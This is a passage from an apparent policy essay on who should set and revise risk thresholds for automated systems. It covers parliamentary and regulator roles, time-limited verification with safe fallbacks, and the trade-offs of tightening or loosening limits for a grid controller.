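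These bodies could share the decision. Parliament could decide which harms count, who deserves special protection and what the upper limits are. A regulator could turn those decisions into numbers, publish its reasons and hear objections. Companies would have to prove that they complied, and treaties would cover harms that cross borders. This resembles the British scheme for industrial safety, in which ministers judged the risk at Canvey Island and HSE later turned their judgment into a general criterion. Its weakness is that the regulator, in turning Parliament's decisions into numbers, could reverse them through a definition that no MP notices. The regulator would therefore need to send Parliament worked cases along with the formula, including cases that the formula permits but people might find shocking.

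### Revising a limit

Whoever sets a risk threshold also has to decide when to review it. The American nuclear safety goals are still based on death rates from the 1980s, partly because nothing requires anyone to update them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying a system for a limited period, after which it must pass again or hand over to a safe fallback. They propose this to make the proofs more reliable, but a regulator could also review the specification when each period ends, so that an old definition of harm would lapse unless someone justified keeping it.

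Some events should prompt a review sooner, such as a death that the specification allowed or the arrival of a cheaper battery. The people affected should also be able to request one, perhaps with a minimum number of signatures low enough for 2,000 equipment users to reach. But companies can't plan around a limit that changes every month, and each new version needs a new proof.

Letting a regulator tighten limits at once but loosen them only after consultation would work for a chatbot, which can decline to answer while people argue. On the grid, a sudden ban on cutting off equipment users would push the controller towards risking a regional blackout, which would also cut off the people the ban was meant to protect.
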